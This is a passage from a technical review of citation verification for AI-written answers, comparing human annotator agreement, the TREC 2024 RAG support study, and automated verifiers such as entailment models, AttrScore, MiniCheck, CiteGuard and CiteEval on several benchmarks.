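| Rashkin and colleagues, annotators with each other | 200 texts per system in each of four datasets | Yes or no | Raw 88–92%; alpha 0.69–0.79 |
| Rashkin and colleagues, annotators with experts | 50 texts from each of two datasets | Yes or no | Raw 78% and 86%; alpha 0.54 and 0.61 |
| Liu, Zhang and Liang | 250 answers | Three levels for a citation; yes or no for a statement | Raw 82.0% and 82.2% |
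| Wu and colleagues | 284 pairs | Yes or no | Raw 85.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | 1,200 answers | 1 to 5 | Alpha 0.774 |
| Verma | 10 citations from each of two collections | On point or not | AC1 0.88 and 0.85 |
| Liu and colleagues (VeriCite) | 15 and 49 citations | Type of error | Kappa 0.763 and 0.634 |

These numbers can't be used to rank the studies, because each statistic behaves differently. In Rashkin and colleagues' work, for example, annotators agreed most often on the sentences about tables, at 92%, but alpha was 0.74. On the chatbot answers based on Wikipedia, they agreed less often, at 88%, but alpha was higher, at 0.79. Chance alone would have produced a lot of agreement on the table sentences, because annotators accepted 85% to 91% of them from every system. For the chatbot answers, the share they accepted ranged from 16% to 92%, depending on the system.

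In their search-engine study, Liu, Zhang and Liang found that citations fully supported about half of all statements. If that also held for the 250 answers, chance agreement would be about 50%, and the 82.2% agreement on statements would correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.64.

The VeriCite figures measure agreement on the kind of error in a citation, not on whether the source supports the claim, because both samples contained only deliberately distorted citations. The samples are also small. With 15 citations, changing one verdict moves kappa by about 0.08.

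CiteEval measures more than whether a source supports a claim. Its raters also marked citations down for redundancy and for ignoring a more credible source. Two raters might therefore agree that a film script supports a statement about physics but disagree on how much to penalize the choice of source.

The doctors' agreement may also be inflated. Wu and colleagues say each doctor scored whether GPT-4's verdict on a pair was correct, so the doctors had apparently seen that verdict before giving their own. If all three leaned toward it, they would have agreed with each other more often than doctors who hadn't seen it.

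Wu and colleagues note that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the doctors more often (88.0%) than individual doctors agreed with each other (85.2% on average). These percentages are not directly comparable, because a majority verdict is steadier than any one doctor's. With three doctors and two possible verdicts, average agreement of 85.2% means that the doctors were unanimous on about 78% of the claim-source pairs. The average doctor therefore matched the majority about 93% of the time, though this figure is inflated because each doctor's own vote counts towards the majority.

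### The TREC 2024 study

A much larger study, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), tested how often human judges from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) agreed with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, when assessing answers from 45 systems to 36 questions. The systems were submitted to the 2024 retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search technology run with NIST. Retrieval-augmented generation is a form of grounded generation in which a system searches for passages and then writes an answer from them.

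The questions, such as how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships, came from Bing search logs and needed long answers. Each system split its answer into sentences and could cite up to 20 passages per sentence. Judging every citation would have cost too much, so the people and the model assessed only the first passage cited for each sentence. That passage was typically 500 to 1,000 characters long, and they judged whether it gave the sentence full, partial or no support.

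GPT-4o labeled all the pairs, with instructions that included the "according to" test. For 22 questions, the human judges assessed 6,742 pairs without seeing GPT-4o's labels. For the other 14 questions, they saw GPT-4o's label before judging each of 4,165 pairs.

When the human judge labeled pairs from scratch, the judge and GPT-4o gave the same label to 56% of them. Thakur and colleagues report the totals for each label and several of the combinations of human and GPT-4o labels. The rest can be calculated by subtraction. The table gives each combination as a percentage of all 6,742 pairs.

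| | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: full | 30.4 | 8.9 | 1.5 | 40.8 |
| Human: partial | 9.8 | 11.9 | 2.8 | 24.5 |
| Human: none | 5.9 | 15.1 | 13.7 | 34.7 |
| Total | 46.1 | 35.9 | 18.0 | 100 |

The totals also give the agreement expected by chance:

0.408 × 0.461 + 0.245 × 0.359 + 0.347 × 0.180 = 0.339

Kappa is therefore (0.56 − 0.339) / (1 − 0.339), or about 0.33. The human judge and the model agreed clearly more often than they would by chance, but their agreement was only a third of the way from chance to perfect.

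When GPT-4o and the human judges disagreed, GPT-4o usually gave the higher level of support. It did so on 31% of all pairs and gave the lower level on 13%. If full support counts as 1, partial as 0.5 and none as 0, GPT-4o's labels average 0.64 and the human judges' labels average 0.53. They also agreed less on which citations had no support, the ones a checker most wants to find. Of the pairs that either labeled "no support", both did so for only 35%, compared with 54% for "full support".

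Part of the gap between this 56% and the percentages above 80% in the other studies comes from the three-level scale. If "partial" and "none" are combined into "not fully supported", agreement rises to 74% and kappa to 0.47. The 56% is also agreement between a person and a model. Only one NIST judge assessed each claim-source pair in the main study, so the figure does not show how often two people would have agreed, or the best a verifier could do.

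Despite the disagreements on individual cases, the human judges and GPT-4o ranked the systems similarly, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) above 0.79. Without ties, a tau of 0.79 means that the two rankings put about nine out of ten pairs of systems in the same order. A judge who is lenient toward every system raises all their scores but may not change their order. GPT-4o's labels may therefore be good enough for comparing systems but unreliable for deciding whether a particular sentence is supported.

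### Seeing the model's label first

When the human judges could see GPT-4o's label, they matched it on 72% of pairs. The agreement expected by chance, calculated from the published totals, was 0.354, so kappa was about 0.57. Of the pairs that either the judges or GPT-4o labelled "no support", the share that both gave that label rose from 35% to 47%.

The simplest explanation is that people tend to accept a label they are shown. Thakur and colleagues suggest that judges accepted GPT-4o's label unless it was obviously wrong. Consistent with this, the sharpest conflicts, where GPT-4o's label was "full" and the person's was "none", did not become rarer. They made up 5.9% of pairs when people judged from scratch and 6.3% when they saw GPT-4o's label.

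But the two conditions covered different questions, so some of the increase may come from easier material. A clean test would have had separate groups judge the same pairs with and without the label. Until someone runs one, judgments from people who saw a model's answer are a doubtful standard for testing that model, because seeing the answer may have swayed them and raised the model's measured accuracy.

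### Judging the disputed pairs again

Thakur and colleagues next asked who was right when the human judge and GPT-4o disagreed. They randomly selected about 15 disputed pairs per question, 537 in all. Another person, independent of NIST, and another model, Llama 3.1 405B, each judged these pairs from scratch.

| Judging condition | New judge | Matched the NIST judge | Matched GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
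| From scratch | Independent person | 31% (kappa −0.03) | 51% (kappa 0.29) |
| From scratch | Llama 3.1 | Kappa −0.20 | Kappa 0.60 |
| GPT-4o's label shown | Independent person | 37% (kappa 0.07) | 52% (kappa 0.27) |
| GPT-4o's label shown | Llama 3.1 | Kappa −0.06 | Kappa 0.46 |

The independent person sided with GPT-4o more often than with the NIST judge. Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that language models can be a reliable alternative to human judges. The result is a reason to doubt the NIST labels, but it is weaker support for GPT-4o, because the independent person also rejected its labels about half the time. A single extra judge also has labeling habits, and this one gave "full support" to half of the disputed pairs, while the NIST judges gave "no support" to 47% of them and both models gave "partial support" to about half.

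The kappa of −0.03 between two people comes from a sample containing only pairs on which the NIST judge and GPT-4o had already disagreed, so it does not mean that people generally agree no better than chance. A new judge who agrees with GPT-4o on one of these pairs must disagree with the NIST judge. The sample also leaves out the 56% of pairs on which the NIST judge and GPT-4o agreed, many of which were presumably easy.

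Nobody judged the undisputed pairs again, so the independent person's overall agreement with the NIST judge is unknown, but it can be roughly estimated. In the from-scratch condition, 44% of pairs were disputed, and the independent person matched the NIST judge on 31% of those, or about 14% of all pairs. Overall agreement would have been 70% if that person had also agreed with every undisputed label, and 64% if they had agreed with 90% of them.

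GPT-4o's advantage is easier to estimate because undisputed labels count equally for both sides. It is 44% of the difference between 51% and 31%, or about nine percentage points across all pairs. This assumes that the disputed pairs in the sample represent the rest, although the sample gave every question equal weight by including about 15 disputed pairs from each.

### Why judges disagree

#### Partial support

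Much of the disagreement comes from the middle of the scale. In the from-scratch condition, either the human judge or GPT-4o had chosen "partial" in more than four-fifths of their mismatches. The label covers everything from a sentence with one unsupported adjective to one that shares little more than a name with its source. Judges have to decide how large a gap rules out full support and how much overlap is enough for partial support.

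One of the answers about Swift included the claim that she became "less naive and more discerning" in her romantic choices as she matured. The cited passage quotes an unnamed source calling her "way less naive" after a breakup. The human judge chose "no support" and GPT-4o chose "partial support". Either label is defensible, because the passage supports "less naive" but attributes the change to a breakup instead of to growing older.

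Without a middle level, judges would instead disagree about whether partially supported claims count as supported. *MedCite* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a study of citations in AI-written medical answers, keeps a "partial" label because earlier research on medical fact-checking found that evidence partially supported 62.4% of claims. A yes-or-no scale would force judges to call each of those claims either supported or unsupported.

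#### Background knowledge

A reader who already knows a fact may not notice that the source leaves it out. One answer in the TREC study included the claim that Swift began dating the singer Harry Styles soon after a breakup. The human judge labeled it fully supported, although the cited passage gave it no support. Thakur and colleagues suspect that in such cases judges rely on memory instead of the passage. Judges may have been more likely to do this because the study had about 300 pairs for each question. After reading dozens of passages about the same person, a judge can easily forget which one contained a particular detail.

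Names also cause disagreement. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, a chatbot answered that John Adams began reading law under James Putnam in 1756, and the source passage gave the name only as "adams". The annotators accepted the answer, but the experts did not, because the source left some doubt about which Adams it meant. In another case the annotators were stricter, rejecting an answer about Ann Veneman because the document never gave her full name. A reader who doesn't recognize the person from the context may think the answer and the source refer to different people.

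Expertise does not necessarily resolve disagreement about whether a source supports a claim. A doctor can follow an inference in a medical article that a layperson would miss, but can also fill in a missing step without noticing.

#### Careless reading

Some disagreements result from plain mistakes. Another sentence about Swift described her romance with Joe Jonas as age-appropriate because both were 19. The passage gives both ages as 19 and calls the romance "perfectly age-appropriate", but the human judge chose "no support". Thakur and colleagues found that judges sometimes missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage.

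Longer texts leave more room for such mistakes. By the end of Rashkin and colleagues' study, annotators were spending about 73 seconds on each chatbot answer and 264 seconds on each news summary. Annotators also agreed least about support for the summaries, with an alpha of 0.69. Length may not have caused the disagreement, though, because a summary also makes more claims, and a single unsupported one is enough for a "no".

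#### Different instructions

Judges can also disagree because they follow different rules. Suppose a claim says that George Harrison released *Wonderwall Music*, his first solo album, in 1967, and the source confirms everything except the year, which it gives as 1968. The claim is unsupported under Rashkin and colleagues' rule because one detail is wrong, but partially supported under Liu, Zhang and Liang's definitions because the source confirms some of it and contradicts the rest.

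A scheme with four labels could give a third result. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separates partial support from contradiction. Under its scheme, evidence is contradictory if it leads to a different answer from the one given. If the user had asked when the album came out, the Harrison citation would be contradictory, so three careful judges could record "no", "partial" and "contradictory" for the same pair.

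The instructions may also explain some of the disagreement in Verma's study. Some of the bad citations were wrong only in the page number, but the analysts saw the whole opinion and were asked whether the cited authority supported the proposition. An analyst who took this literally could accept a citation with the wrong page number. Each analyst judged 23 citations per collection, including the ten shared ones. Two analysts matched the intended labels on more than 91% of citations in both collections, while the third matched 77% on court opinions and 70% on briefs. The third analyst may have been less careful, or may have applied a different but reasonable rule.

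### Error or real ambiguity

How researchers should handle disagreement between judges depends on whether it comes from error or ambiguity. More training, shorter passages and a second reading can reduce errors. If the text allows two verdicts, more careful reading will not settle the disagreement, and forcing judges to agree will hide the ambiguity.

Researchers explain the disagreements differently. Rashkin and colleagues found that most disagreements between annotators and experts came from vague wording in the source or the generated text, which experts tended to treat strictly and annotators leniently. Thakur and colleagues describe many of the human judges' mistakes as failures to read the passage carefully. Both accounts may be right, since the TREC judges had far more pairs to judge on each subject than Rashkin and colleagues' experts did.

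Deciding whether a label is wrong also takes judgment. One sentence about Swift said that "some partners" reportedly took advantage of her naivety, but the passage reported this about only one partner. The human judge labeled the sentence "full support" and GPT-4o labeled it "partial". Thakur and colleagues count GPT-4o's label as the mistake, but it is correct under a strict rule that every detail needs support, because the passage doesn't support the plural.

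Liu and colleagues argue that the remaining disagreement in VeriCite comes from borderline cases. As evidence, they report that a machine-learning expert confirmed 83.3% of the labels the two annotators had agreed on in the smaller sample, and all of them in the larger one. But the expert reviewed only those labels, so the review doesn't show why the annotators disagreed on the others. The unconfirmed labels in the smaller sample also show that two people can agree on a label that a third considers wrong.

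A better test is to show the judges the relevant sentence in the source and let them reconsider. If one of them had missed it, the disagreement should disappear. If both keep their verdicts and can explain them, the text or the instructions are probably ambiguous. Written reasons also help. Rashkin and colleagues required them in their pilot rounds and used them to find recurring errors and improve the instructions. They dropped the requirement for the main study, and average times fell. For chatbot answers, the average went from 375 seconds to 137 at the start of the main study.

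More judges per claim-source pair would also help distinguish mistakes from real ambiguity. If nine out of ten people accept a citation, the tenth has probably made a mistake, but an even split suggests a real ambiguity. These studies usually have two or three judges per pair, so a single dissent could mean either.

Researchers handle doubtful cases differently. Rashkin and colleagues let their experts mark an item as "either option acceptable". Xu and colleagues average the three ratings, which preserves some of the disagreement in the score. Wu and colleagues take the majority verdict, which removes any disagreement. Their three doctors were divided on about 22% of the pairs, and a verifier that gives the minority verdict on one of these counts as wrong, even if the source allows both readings.

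## How automated verifiers judge support

A verifier is a program that takes a claim and a source text and returns a verdict or score on whether the source supports the claim. Some verifiers are entailment models, which classify how one text relates to another. Others are small models trained to check citations, or large language models that follow a written instruction. A few search for evidence before deciding, so their verdicts may not measure whether the cited source supports the claim.

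A claim and source from Goo and colleagues show the differences. An AI research tool wrote that "unsupervised fine-tuning may require further supervised or RL-based alignment for optimal performance". Fine-tuning is extra training for an existing model, and alignment here means a later round of training that uses human examples or rewards to improve the model's behavior. The cited passage only compares fine-tuning with retrieval-augmented generation and does not mention alignment. Goo and colleagues checked this pair with one verifier, AttrScore, which labeled the claim unsupported. All other verdicts and scores given below for this pair are illustrative.

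### Why counting shared words fails

The verifier that needs the least computation would count the words that a claim and a source share. One such measure, Jaccard overlap, divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. For example, "hypertension eased because of the medicine" supports the claim "the drug lowered blood pressure", but the two share only "the" out of ten distinct words, so their overlap is 0.10. "The drug never lowered blood pressure" contradicts the claim but shares five of six distinct words with it, so the overlap is 0.83.

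A passage that contradicts a claim has to be about the same subject, so it tends to use the same vocabulary. It may differ from a supporting passage only by a "never", a changed number or a swapped name. Goo and colleagues measured this overlap on SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels, and found an average of 0.064 for supporting passages and 0.055 for refuting ones. AttrScore separated the two groups better, averaging 0.83 and 0.50, although 0.50 is still high for passages that refute the claim.

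### Entailment models

An entailment model takes the source passage as its premise and the claim as its hypothesis. It reads them together and produces a raw score for each of three classes: entailment, contradiction and neutral. Neutral means that the premise settles the matter neither way. A formula called softmax turns the raw scores *z* into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(entailment) = exp(*z*_entailment) / [exp(*z*_entailment) + exp(*z*_neutral) + exp(*z*_contradiction)]

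Suppose the raw scores for the fine-tuning pair are 0 for entailment, 2 for neutral and −0.7 for contradiction. The probabilities are then 0.11, 0.83 and 0.06. A checker usually compares the entailment probability with a threshold, often 0.5, so the verdict here is "unsupported". This step merges neutral with contradiction, so the verdict doesn't show whether the source contradicts the claim or doesn't address it.

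Many of these models read only a few hundred words at a time, so a checker has to divide a long source into pieces *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, score each piece, and combine the results. The usual rule takes the highest score:

score(claim) = max over *j* of P(entailment | *d*ⱼ, claim)

*MiniCheck* compares several tools that check a claim against a source piece by piece. AlignScore splits the source at sentence boundaries into pieces of about 350 words. SummaC splits it into sentences or paragraphs, and one version feeds all the scores into a small trained layer instead of keeping only the highest. Goo and colleagues use windows of 600 characters that start every 300 characters, so text cut off at the end of one window appears again in the next.

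Taking the maximum favors long sources. With those settings, a source of 15,300 characters, or about 2,500 words, has 50 windows. If each window had an independent 2% chance of wrongly passing an unsupported claim, the chance of at least one false pass would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Overlapping windows are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but every extra window adds another chance of a false pass. Very small pieces can split up the evidence, causing a supported claim to fail. *MiniCheck* reports that SummaC's overall results improved when it was switched from sentences to paragraphs.

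Entailment models can also miss one unsupported detail in a claim that is mostly right. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a summary sentence that says some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the interview it summarizes, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labor. The source therefore fails to support one of the sentence's four facts. To catch this, a model has to check every fact and connect remarks made at different points in the conversation.

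### Small models trained to check citations

Few collections of real citation errors are large enough to train a model, so researchers make their own. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AttrScore, which sorts citations into three classes. A citation is "attributable" if the source fully supports the claim, "contradictory" if the claim conflicts with the source, and "extrapolatory" if the source contains too little information to decide.

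Yue and colleagues started with questions, such as which apostle had a thorn in his side, that came with a known answer and a passage containing it. ChatGPT rewrote the short answers as full-sentence claims, and a program then altered either the claim or the passage.

| Alteration | Claim | Passage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Paul had a thorn in his side | Traces the phrase "thorn in the flesh" to Paul | Attributable |
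| Change the answer | Phillip had a thorn in his side | Traces the phrase to Paul | Contradictory |
| Change the passage | Paul had a thorn in his side | Traces the phrase to John | Contradictory |
| Replace the passage | Paul had a thorn in his side | Describes the old letter called thorn | Extrapolatory |

The altered passage about John is useful because the claim is still true, so a model that relied on its memory of the Bible would accept it. Training on this example teaches the model to follow the passage instead. Yue and colleagues trained models of various sizes on 20,000 such examples and about 44,000 from existing datasets for fact-checking, entailment and summarization. A trained model reads the claim and the source and generates one of the three labels. Goo and colleagues use the probability it assigns to "attributable" as a score.

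Replacing the passage produces easy negative examples, since an article about a letter of the alphabet has little to do with an apostle. Real citation errors are often closer to the fine-tuning pair, where the passage is on topic but lacks the claim. AttrScore caught that error, but Goo and colleagues found that such cases are harder in general. AttrScore gave unrelated passages from the same paper an average score of 0.20, compared with 0.50 for passages that refuted the claim.

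*MiniCheck* makes harder examples by controlling exactly which evidence is missing. One of its claims places more than 5,000 migrants from a caravan in the Tijuana Stadium and gives the stadium's capacity as 3,000. From a claim like this, language models build training pairs in five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts, such as the stadium's capacity.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact, so that the fact follows only from both together. For the capacity, one sentence says that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people and the other that a renovation doubled its capacity.
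3. GPT-4 writes a short news article that includes all these sentences without stating the conclusions. This article supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another version with one sentence left out, such as the original figure of 1,500. This version should no longer support the claim.
5. A program pairs each article with different combinations of the facts. The version without the 1,500 still supports the statement about the caravan but not the one about the capacity.

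GPT-4 also checks the results. In 53% of cases, the article with a missing sentence still supported the claim, and the researchers discarded it. The same claim appears with nearly identical articles, some that support it and some that don't, so the model can't learn to judge by topic.

A second method starts from real news articles. GPT-4 summarizes part of an article in one sentence, and a program deletes the article's sentences one at a time while GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary still follow from the rest. Each method produced about 7,000 pairs. The researchers added 21,000 existing entailment examples to train the best model, which has 770 million parameters. It returns only a score between 0 and 1. If it gave the fine-tuning pair a low score, perhaps 0.1, an editor would know that something is wrong but not that the missing part is alignment.

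Artificial errors can also be easy to detect for reasons their makers did not intend. *CoVeGAT* (Bader, Arunkumar and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 500 genuine pairs of claims and quotations and 500 false ones, made by changing the genuine pairs as little as possible. A simple baseline built on a small language model reached 96.4% accuracy, compared with 82.5% for the best large language models. The alterations may have left a pattern that a simple method can detect, since the small model is probably no better at understanding support. If so, the result would not carry over to mistakes that writers make naturally.

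The best choice of verifier also depends on the material. *Attribute or Abstain* (2024) compared three verifiers on long-document tasks. MiniCheck did best on questions about scientific papers, while an entailment model called TRUE did best on Wikipedia questions and government reports.

### Language models as judges

A general-purpose language model can judge support without special training. The user gives it an instruction, the claim and the source, and a program extracts the verdict from its reply. In *MiniCheck*, the model must answer "yes" if the document substantiates all the information in the claim and "no" otherwise. Yue and colleagues define their three classes in the prompt and ask the model to choose one. Hu and colleagues offer four answers: supportive, insufficient, contradictory or irrelevant.

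For the fine-tuning pair, a careful judge would answer "no" on the yes-or-no scale and "extrapolatory" on the three-way scale. On the four-way scale, it could reasonably choose "insufficient", because the passage is about fine-tuning, or "irrelevant", because it contains nothing about alignment. The wording of the instruction also affects results. In Yue and colleagues' tests on citations from a search engine, ChatGPT's score ranged from 45% to 62% across four prompts for the same task.

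Yue and colleagues also found that about 31% of GPT-4's mistakes came from overlooking fine details and 22% from misunderstanding the labels. For example, a chatbot answered that the publisher of the game *GTA 6* had not officially announced a release date. The source included a likely date and the words "no official confirmation", which support the answer. GPT-4 labeled the pair extrapolatory because the source did not confirm an announcement, but the claim was that none had been made.

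Another 14% of the mistakes involved comparisons such as "equal to" and "approximately equal to". A chatbot said the average salary of an Amazon software engineer was $131,930, but its source said $132,147. GPT-4 accepted the citation because the figures were "very close", while the human annotators marked it contradictory. That verdict depends on how much precision the reader expects, as with the rounded numbers in VeriCite.

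In the remaining cases, GPT-4 tended to ignore the context in the source, and Yue and colleagues suspect it may have relied on prior knowledge. A model could easily make this error with the fine-tuning claim, which is a common view in machine learning but doesn't appear in the cited passage. These results are from 2023, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but a judge with more knowledge also has more opportunities to fill gaps in the source.

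Judges can also be too strict. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CiteGuard*, describe a sentence that names a technique "Variational Information Maximization" and cites a paper titled "The IM Algorithm: A variational approach to Information Maximization". The judge could not determine whether the paper supported the claim. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the slight difference in terminology. GPT-4o accepted 16% to 17% of correct citations when it saw only the cited papers' abstracts, and 36% to 38% when it saw the full text.

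### Where entailment and support diverge

All the verifiers so far check, in some form, whether the source entails the claim. Their judgments can differ from a careful reader's for several reasons.

Arithmetic is the simplest case. A source saying that a renovation doubled a stadium's capacity of 1,500 supports the figure of 3,000, but a model trained on simpler sentence pairs may reject that figure because it doesn't appear in the source. Other calculations rely on statements made earlier in the same answer. Xu and colleagues mention a chatbot that used its own earlier sentences to calculate that an Oreo without its filling has 21.6 calories. Those sentences need sources, but no source has to contain the result.

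Common knowledge also makes support harder to judge. In another of their examples, an answer gives the molecular formula of phenol, but the retrieved text gives only its molar mass. A strict model would label the claim unsupported, while a chemist might see no need for a citation. *MiniCheck* gives a less technical example, the claim that a woman "lived with and later married James Ballard in Spean Bridge". The passage only places the couple in the town after their marriage. Many readers would assume that they also married there, but the passage doesn't say so.

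Hedged wording can mislead a verifier whether it appears in the source or in the claim. If a source reports that a drug may reduce pain and the claim leaves out "may", the two sentences look nearly identical, but the source does not entail the claim. A claim such as "fine-tuning may require further alignment" is so cautious that hardly any passage would contradict it, so a verifier that treats the absence of conflict as support will pass it.

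Claims that need several sources together can be hard to verify because many verifiers check each source alone. *MiniCheck* assumes that one document is enough to support each claim and takes the highest score among the documents. Joining the sources before the check helps only if they all fit in the model's input.

The entailment test works least well for legal arguments by analogy. Suppose a lawyer cites a decision that required a company to preserve its emails, and argues that another company must therefore preserve its chat messages. The decision does not mention chat messages, so it cannot entail the conclusion. The citation is still proper if the brief describes the decision accurately and presents the rest as an analogy. A verifier can check the description, but the court must decide whether the reasoning extends to chat messages.

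### Verifiers that search before deciding

When a cited source doesn't support a claim, a verifier can search for one that does. Goo and colleagues' system first checks each claim against its cited passage with AttrScore. If the passage fails, the system uses BM25, a standard word-matching formula, to rank the other passages the AI tool had retrieved, then checks the top one with AttrScore. If that passage supports the claim, the system moves the citation to it. Otherwise, it marks the sentence for human review.

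The second check is necessary because BM25 could return a passage that contradicts the claim as easily as one that supports it. In one case, an AI tool wrote that certain attacks are used to identify leaks of sensitive information, but cited a passage that only described training on sensitive data. The system found another passage about such an attack and corrected the citation. For the fine-tuning claim, the system found no supporting passage and marked the citation as unverified.

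CiteGuard searches the wider literature and never judges the cited source directly. It starts with an excerpt from which someone has removed the citation, and a language model tries to find the missing paper. At each step, the model writes down its reasoning and takes one action:

- search titles and abstracts in Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and sort the results by relevance or number of citations;
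- search the full text of many papers for a phrase;
- search within a single paper;
- request the text surrounding the excerpt;
- select a paper as the answer.

CiteGuard's main test counts an answer as correct if it is the paper the human author cited. The best version found that paper for 68.1% of 130 computer science excerpts, close to the 69.2% people achieved. One could check an existing citation by comparing CiteGuard's choice with the cited paper. For the fine-tuning claim, CiteGuard might search for "fine-tuning alignment" and select a paper about training models with human feedback. A mismatch would be a reason to check the citation more closely.

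This measures whether a human author would cite the same work, not whether the work supports the claim. Several papers may be equally suitable. For a sentence about behavioral cloning, which trains machines by imitation, the original author cited a 1988 paper on a self-driving vehicle and CiteGuard suggested a 2001 paper on the method. Human annotators considered both relevant, but only the 1988 paper counts as a match. Choi and colleagues therefore also report how often CiteGuard's suggestions agree with a list of papers that annotators accepted.

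The opposite error, accepting a citation that doesn't support the claim, is more serious when checking support. In the VeriCite example, a paper reported a figure of 32% where its source gave 23%. CiteGuard could correctly identify that source from the subject of the sentence and pass the citation despite the wrong number. Its instructions also encourage loose matches. If a search fails, the model is told to search for parts of the claim separately, because the citation probably supports only the concept just before it. This is sensible for finding a paper, but a check on support has to cover the whole claim.

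CiteGuard's result also depends on which papers Semantic Scholar contains. If the cited paper is missing from that database, CiteGuard cannot select it, however well the paper supports the claim.

### Rating a citation by the edits it needs

Xu and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no judgment of support is too narrow a measure of citation quality. If an answer cites a film script for a claim about inertia, an entailment model that reads only the script cannot take into account that a physics book was also available. Their method, CiteEval, therefore uses the user's question, the whole answer and every retrieved passage, including those the answer does not cite.

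The evaluator first decides where each sentence of the answer comes from: the question, the retrieved passages, earlier sentences in the answer, or the model's own knowledge. It then rates only the sentences based at least partly on the retrieved passages and lists the changes that would improve their citations.

| Edit | Reason |
|---|---|
| Delete a misleading citation | The source is irrelevant |
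| Delete a substandard citation | The source is relevant, but a better one is available |
| Delete a redundant citation | The other citations already provide enough evidence |
| Add evidence | The current citations leave some or all of the sentence unsupported |
| Add a refinement | A better source should replace a weaker one |
| Add credibility | The evidence is complete, but another source would strengthen it |

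The evaluator then rates the original citations from 1 to 5. In the automated version, GPT-4o can list the edits and choose the rating itself, or a formula can calculate the rating from the edits:

rating = *b* + Σ *d*ₖ × (*n*ₖ / *n*)

Here *n*ₖ is the number of edits of type *k*, *n* is the total number of edits, *d*ₖ is the weight of that type and *b* is a constant. Xu and colleagues chose the weights that best reproduced human ratings on a development set of 200 answers. Additions lowered the rating more than the corresponding deletions, so an answer was penalized more for a missing source than for an unnecessary one. The final version combines the formula's rating with GPT-4o's.

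CiteEval measures how good the choice of citations is, given the sources available. The same claim and source can receive a 5 when no better source was retrieved and a lower rating when one was. The available sources also limit the rating when they cover only part of a sentence. In one example, an answer explains that a network hub repeats everything it receives, whereas a switch can direct traffic. The cited passage supports the part about hubs, but no retrieved passage covers switches. No better citation was available, but Xu and colleagues still withhold the top rating because a reader cannot verify the whole sentence.

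The fine-tuning pair shows how this method can fail to penalize an unsupported citation. If the evaluator classifies the passage as partly supporting the sentence, it can recommend deleting the citation as misleading and give it a low rating. But Goo and colleagues found no retrieved passage that supported the claim, so the evaluator could instead attribute the sentence to the model's own knowledge. CiteEval would then leave the citation unrated, and it would not lower the answer's score.

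## How verifiers perform against human labels

To measure a verifier, researchers run it on labeled claim-citation pairs and count how often its verdicts match the labels. The pairs and the rule for scoring verdicts form a benchmark. The same verifier can score very well on one benchmark and poorly on another, largely because some bad citations are much easier to detect than others.

### Where the bad citations come from

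Real citation errors are scarce, which makes it hard to test verifiers as well as train them. One solution is to have people label cited sentences written by AI systems. These contain errors that readers would encounter, but a verifier related to the system that wrote them may miss the same errors. GPT-4 correctly judged about 85% of the claim-source pairs that Yue and colleagues collected from Microsoft's New Bing. They warn against reading too much into that figure because New Bing ran on GPT-4.

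Other researchers produce the errors themselves. Hu and colleagues built about 161,000 pairs from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between people, works and other things. They started with the facts needed to answer a question. They then deleted one fact to produce partial support, swapped the answer for another item of the same type to produce a contradiction, or substituted unrelated facts to produce an irrelevant source. ChatGPT wrote up each set of facts as a citation.

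All 25 evaluators that Hu and colleagues tested did poorly on partial support. After training on these examples, most of the language models scored above 90% in every category. As with CoVeGAT's altered quotations, the models may have learned to spot traces of the alterations. Training also helped on other data, but a score above 90% on familiar errors is weak evidence of how well a model will detect unfamiliar ones.

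As with AttrScore's training examples, an unrelated source is much easier to reject than one that is on topic but lacks the claim. Even a verifier that misses most subtle errors will therefore score high on a benchmark made mostly of unrelated sources.

A benchmark also needs a score that a verifier cannot inflate by always giving the more common verdict. Many benchmarks therefore use balanced accuracy, for which *HalluGuard* (2025) gives the formula

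balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

TP is the number of supported claims that the verifier accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of unsupported claims that it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. A verifier that accepts every claim scores 50%, however common supported claims are.

### Older benchmarks and their current scores

TRUE is the name of both a 2022 re-evaluation of methods for checking factual consistency and an entailment model with 11 billion parameters. The model later did well on *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024), which combines seven datasets of AI-written answers into one yes-or-no task with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims.

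AttributionBench uses macro-F1. For any one label, precision is the share of the verifier's uses of that label that are right, and recall is the share of cases deserving the label that receive it. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

On the four datasets that also supplied training examples, the TRUE model averaged 72.2 without further training, and GPT-4 averaged 73.3 when it reasoned step by step. On the other three, TRUE averaged 80.5 and GPT-4 averaged 78.9. GPT-3.5 reached about 80 after training on AttributionBench.

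Li and colleagues examined more than 300 of GPT-3.5's errors. About two-thirds came from overlooking details or failing to draw an inference. Another 27% arose because the annotators had read the whole web page, while the model received only an extract, so some of these "errors" may have been correct judgments of the extract.

Parts of AttributionBench are still hard for newer models. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 on 40 pairs from each of four AttributionBench datasets. The models matched 93% and 88% of the human labels on short factual answers, but only 58% and 63% on ExpertQA, which contains specialist questions.

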